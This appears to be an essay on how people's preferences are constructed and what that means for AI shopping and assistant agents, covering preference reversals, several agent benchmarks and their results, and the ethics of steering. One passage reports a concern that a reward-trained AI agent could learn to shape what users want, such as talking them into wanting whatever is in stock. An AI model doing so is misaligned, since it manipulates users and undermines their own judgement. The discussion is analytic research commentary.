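The two bets are each worth 9 chips on average. People first chose between them, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88% put a higher price on the riskier bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one.

Someone with this pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they value the riskier bet at 14 chips and the safer one at 10. They should be willing to buy the riskier bet for 14 chips, exchange it for the safer one, which they prefer, and sell that for 10. This would leave them with no bet and 4 fewer chips.

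The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They tested thirteen possible explanations, including that people behave differently when psychologists run the experiment, and the reversals persisted. In a later experiment by Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, circular preferences caused only 10% of the reversals. The rest arose because people valued a bet differently when they priced it than when they chose between bets. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas they pay more attention to the probabilities when they choose.

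The same thing happens when the options are not gambles. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives.

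Tversky and colleagues suggest that people who have to choose often pick the option that is better on the most important attribute, because that is easier than weighing one attribute against another and easier to justify. An agent that learns from pairwise comparisons, such as a traveller's choices between flights, may therefore infer a larger weight on that attribute than an agent that asks how much cheaper a flight with a stop would have to be to match a direct one. Collecting more answers of either kind wouldn't remove this difference.

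Some preferences are less fragile than this. Slovic applies the idea to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a home, a car or surgery. He reports that two teams of economists eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Buying the same groceries every week provides plenty of repetition and some feedback, which someone buying their first pair of hiking boots lacks.

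### What sweater buyers could and couldn't answer

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) opens with the example of a novice buying hiking boots. The novice can give an agent a size, a price and a colour, but may not realise that boots come in narrow and wide fittings, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects where they can safely walk. Someone who doesn't know why lug depth matters can't give a useful answer when the agent asks which depth they want.

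Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics to describe how the agent should handle different product features. For a *search feature*, such as price, the agent can ask shoppers what they want. For an *experience feature*, it has to show examples, because people recognise what they like only when they see it. For a *credence feature*, it has to explain the options, as when a shopper must choose between viscose and lyocell without knowing what either is.

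In a test of this, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person saw a question about each of ten features and could answer it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten directly. Eleven people asked for both kinds of help, and the other fourteen asked for only one. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so a designer can't assign the features to fixed categories.

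The study shows that people often want help before they answer. It gives weaker evidence that the help produced real preferences, because any written preference counted as a success, even if someone typed "V-neck, I suppose" just to get to the next question.

### A benchmark with hesitant shoppers

CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, has three catalogues and 100 simulated users for each:

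| Catalogue | Items | Features | Features the user has a view on at the start | Features the user could have a view on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M clothes | 37,570 | 77 | 3.9 | 36.7 |
| MovieLens films | 26,637 | 92 | 1.7 | 87.6 |
| Goodreads books | 39,050 | 102 | 3.8 | 88.2 |

The last two columns are averages. Each simulated user represents a real customer, and the target is an item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features they have formed an opinion about. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, so it has to find the target and leave the user able to recognise it.

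Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start. When it had to learn them in conversation, it succeeded 27.6% of the time. The next table gives the success rate of each model in conversation, in per cent:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 | 28 |
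| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, had the best average, apparently because it typically used all five turns of conversation. GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations and focused on searching. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said. One user wanted a film with "a strong adult female lead", and the model asked how strict that requirement was.

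Much of the difficulty comes from users' need for examples and explanations. When the agent could simply ask the user about every feature, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time, about twice its rate with all three kinds of feature. The agents' instructions summarised the three kinds, yet none of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. They did show examples, but often described them only by features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-4.1 mini did worse on all three catalogues when it had access to the user's past ratings.

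The benchmark is harder than real shopping for several reasons. It sorts product features by purchase history, so a value that is rare in the catalogue tends to count as one the user can't judge without an explanation. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can judge a book's author. The program that identifies which features an agent has asked about is right only 74% of the time, so some good questions get no credit.

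CoShop is also too easy in another way. Its users never form a preference that conflicts with the target item, and they never change their minds. Each preference exists from the start, and the agent reveals it by taking the right action. CoShop therefore tests whether an agent can help people discover what suits them, but not what happens when the conversation itself determines what they want.

These models date from early 2026 or before, and there seem to be no published CoShop results for their successors. Other benchmarks cover some newer models.

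### Tests before and after CoShop

The users in *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) know what they want but only hint at it. A traveller who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is always packed. Agents planning trips for these users gave answers that met every preference only 20% of the time on average. When agents could offer only one option per booking, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 26% of preferences by asking, the most of any model.

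GPT-4o scored 0.71 out of 1 when it could offer several options for each booking, and 0.33 when it could offer only one. With several options, it uncovered just 15% of preferences, but the score counted only its best suggestion. An agent that offers many suggestions can therefore score well while learning little about the user, although the user still has to find the good one.

*ACCORD* (2026), published in August, adds preferences that change or appear during the conversation. Some are impossible to meet, so the agent has to negotiate a substitute. Others are "triggered": a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates wants them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five models, satisfied each kind of preference, on a scale from 0 to 1:

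| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, but not stated at first | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to meet, with an acceptable substitute | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by something the agent mentions | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Even this model satisfied every preference in fewer than 30% of tasks. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step made no consistent difference.

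The low score for triggered preferences in shopping is based on little evidence, since the 100 shopping tasks contain only about 35 such preferences. Some are also implausible. In one task, a user buying protein powder wants exactly 19 servings but says so only if the agent mentions that number, and few people would discover such a wish by hearing about it.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests a simpler skill, recognizing what the agent needs to ask. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and receives a history of 3,051 things its user has done. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the history shows which restaurant, but only the user can say what time and for how many people.

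Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right, including the user's preferences, in only 47.7% of the 130 tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that it could get only from the user. When the models didn't ask, they guessed or accepted the app's defaults. One agent booked a round trip on the app's default dates without considering whether to change them.

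An extra step before each task, in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them, had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 5:

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 39.2% | 53.8% |
| Necessary details the agent asked for | 25.7% | 85.0% |
| Requests that sought a new, necessary detail | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 |

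More than half of the requests were now unnecessary, but there were fewer than 1.5 messages per task, and most people would probably accept that in return for the right booking. The agents also did worse when a user's habits had recently changed, for instance from window seats to aisle seats, though only ten tasks involved such a change.

The users in Ning and colleagues' work can answer every necessary question. If agents often fail to ask people who know the answer, they are unlikely to notice when someone needs an explanation before they can answer.

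### When the answer comes before the preference

Suppose an agent asks a novice hiker to choose between pairs of boots that differ only in the depth of their lugs. The hiker doesn't know which depth is better and guesses. After ten guesses, five each way, a Bradley–Terry fit gives lug depth a weight of zero. An expert who walks only on gravel paths and doesn't care about lug depth would get the same weight. A minute's explanation would change the novice's answers but not the expert's, so the agent should treat the two differently, but it can't distinguish them using only the ten comparisons.

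The novice may instead pick the deeper lugs the first time, because more sounds better, and then stick to that answer. After ten consistent choices, the agent gives lug depth a large weight. Repeating old questions can reveal unstable judgements, like those about kidney patients, but it wouldn't help here, because the agent's questions have helped create a preference that is now stable.

A researcher could detect this across many people by varying the order or form of the questions, much as the casino experiment did. If the preferences existed before the questions, the average weights should be the same for each version, apart from chance. An agent with one user can't run this test, because it can't undo the effect of the first question before trying another.

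Active learning makes the problem worse. A Bayesian agent will often expect to learn the most from questions about attributes the user has never mentioned or considered. If the user has not yet formed a preference about lug depth, their answer to a question about it can't be evidence of one, but the agent becomes more confident anyway.

One advantage of comparisons over direct questions is that a choice between two real sweaters also shows people examples, which can help them discover experience features they couldn't describe. Comparisons do little for credence features. Two fabrics may look identical on a screen, so the agent has to explain the difference before the user's choice can reflect a preference for one over the other.

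Slovic quotes a more constructive response from his work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein on putting a value on the environment. They argued that if questions shape people's values, the people asking should work like architects, who build something defensible, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. They recommended using multiattribute utility theory to do this. On this view, the hiker's weights are worth having even if they didn't exist that morning, provided the hiker understood the attributes and can explain the trade-offs. But then researchers can't judge the agent by how closely it recovered a hidden set of weights, as most tests with simulated users do.

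### Helping or steering

An agent that helps people form preferences also influences which ones they form. Slovic recounts that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem for doctors. In the standard model of informed consent, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides. But if the patient's preferences form during the consultation, the doctor is helping to form them. MacLean thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, though he offered no simple rules for how.

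A shopping agent may have a motive to sell, which a doctor usually lacks. Suppose a hiker can buy plain boots for $120 or waterproof ones for $180, and would pay nothing extra for waterproofing. The agent describes how miserable wet feet are, and the hiker now values waterproofing at $100. Buying the waterproof pair means a regret of $60 under the hiker's earlier preferences. Under the new ones, it is the right choice, and buying the plain pair would mean a regret of $40. These figures are the same whether the agent gave useful advice or a sales pitch.

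*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that defining success as satisfying the preferences people express fails to distinguish an AI system that respects their judgement from one that gains their agreement by shaping what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains how training could encourage the second kind. A system that earns rewards across many requests does better if users make requests that are easy to satisfy, so it has an incentive to persuade them to. A shopping agent rewarded for customer satisfaction could learn to talk people into wanting whatever is in stock.

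One remedy they discuss is an AI system that has preferences about how to carry out each request but none about which requests it receives, so it would have no reason to influence what users ask for. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

An agent also influences a user's choice when it says nothing. A novice buying boots who never hears about lug depth (how deep the tread is) will choose by price and colour. Two honest agents could also lead the same person to buy different boots if one mentions width first and the other mentions waterproofing first.

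### Preferences and values

A deeper objection is that even settled preferences are an incomplete guide to what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference only ranks one option above another, without the reason for the ranking. An agent that learns only the ranking may generalise in a way the person would reject. Suppose a shopper picks a linen shirt over a polyester one, and the agent later has to choose a winter coat. If the shopper was trying to avoid plastic, the agent should look for wool, but if they only wanted to stay cool in summer, the agent can infer little about coats from the shirt.

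Some values may also have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. This person may prefer neither, without thinking them equally good. If they did think them equally good, an extra $100 a year in one country should decide the choice, but it might well not. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

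Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that much of this matters little for everyday tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single score is good enough. This concession doesn't extend to allocating kidneys. It would cover most of what shopping agents do, but it assumes that users already know how to make the trade-off, and none of the 25 people asked about sweaters could answer every question without help.

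Another reply is to aim for the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This suits the hiker, who would want the right width after a minute's explanation. It doesn't help when someone's tastes change without their learning anything, or when they have adapted to poor conditions or an addictive product, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed.

Designers can also keep the formal model without requiring it to rank everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend CP-nets, among other models, because they can leave two options unranked. An agent could then present a hard choice to the user instead of settling it by arithmetic.

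An old worry is that others can exploit an agent whose ranking has gaps. Suppose the agent holds a flight with a free meal and ranks neither that flight nor a train journey above the other. It trades the flight for the train, then trades the train for the same flight without the meal, since it doesn't rank those two either. It ends up with a plainly worse option than it started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a simple defence, which is to refuse any option worse than one the agent has already given up, so in this example the agent would keep the train.

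A CP-net can leave a pair of options unranked for several reasons. Most pairs of Susan's outfits are unranked only because she doesn't care about coats, hats and shoes, so an agent needn't ask her about those. In other pairs, the person may have a clear preference about a trade-off, which a CP-net can't record, or may not have thought about the attribute at all. An agent meant to consult the user only about hard choices therefore needs more than a CP-net to find them.

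Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop treating the user's preferences as the target. They think an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to negotiate. For shopping, these standards might cover what the agent must explain before it asks the user to choose, and whose interests it may consider when deciding what to mention first. Shops and their customers are unlikely to agree on these standards, especially on whether the agent should point out that the cheaper boots are good enough.
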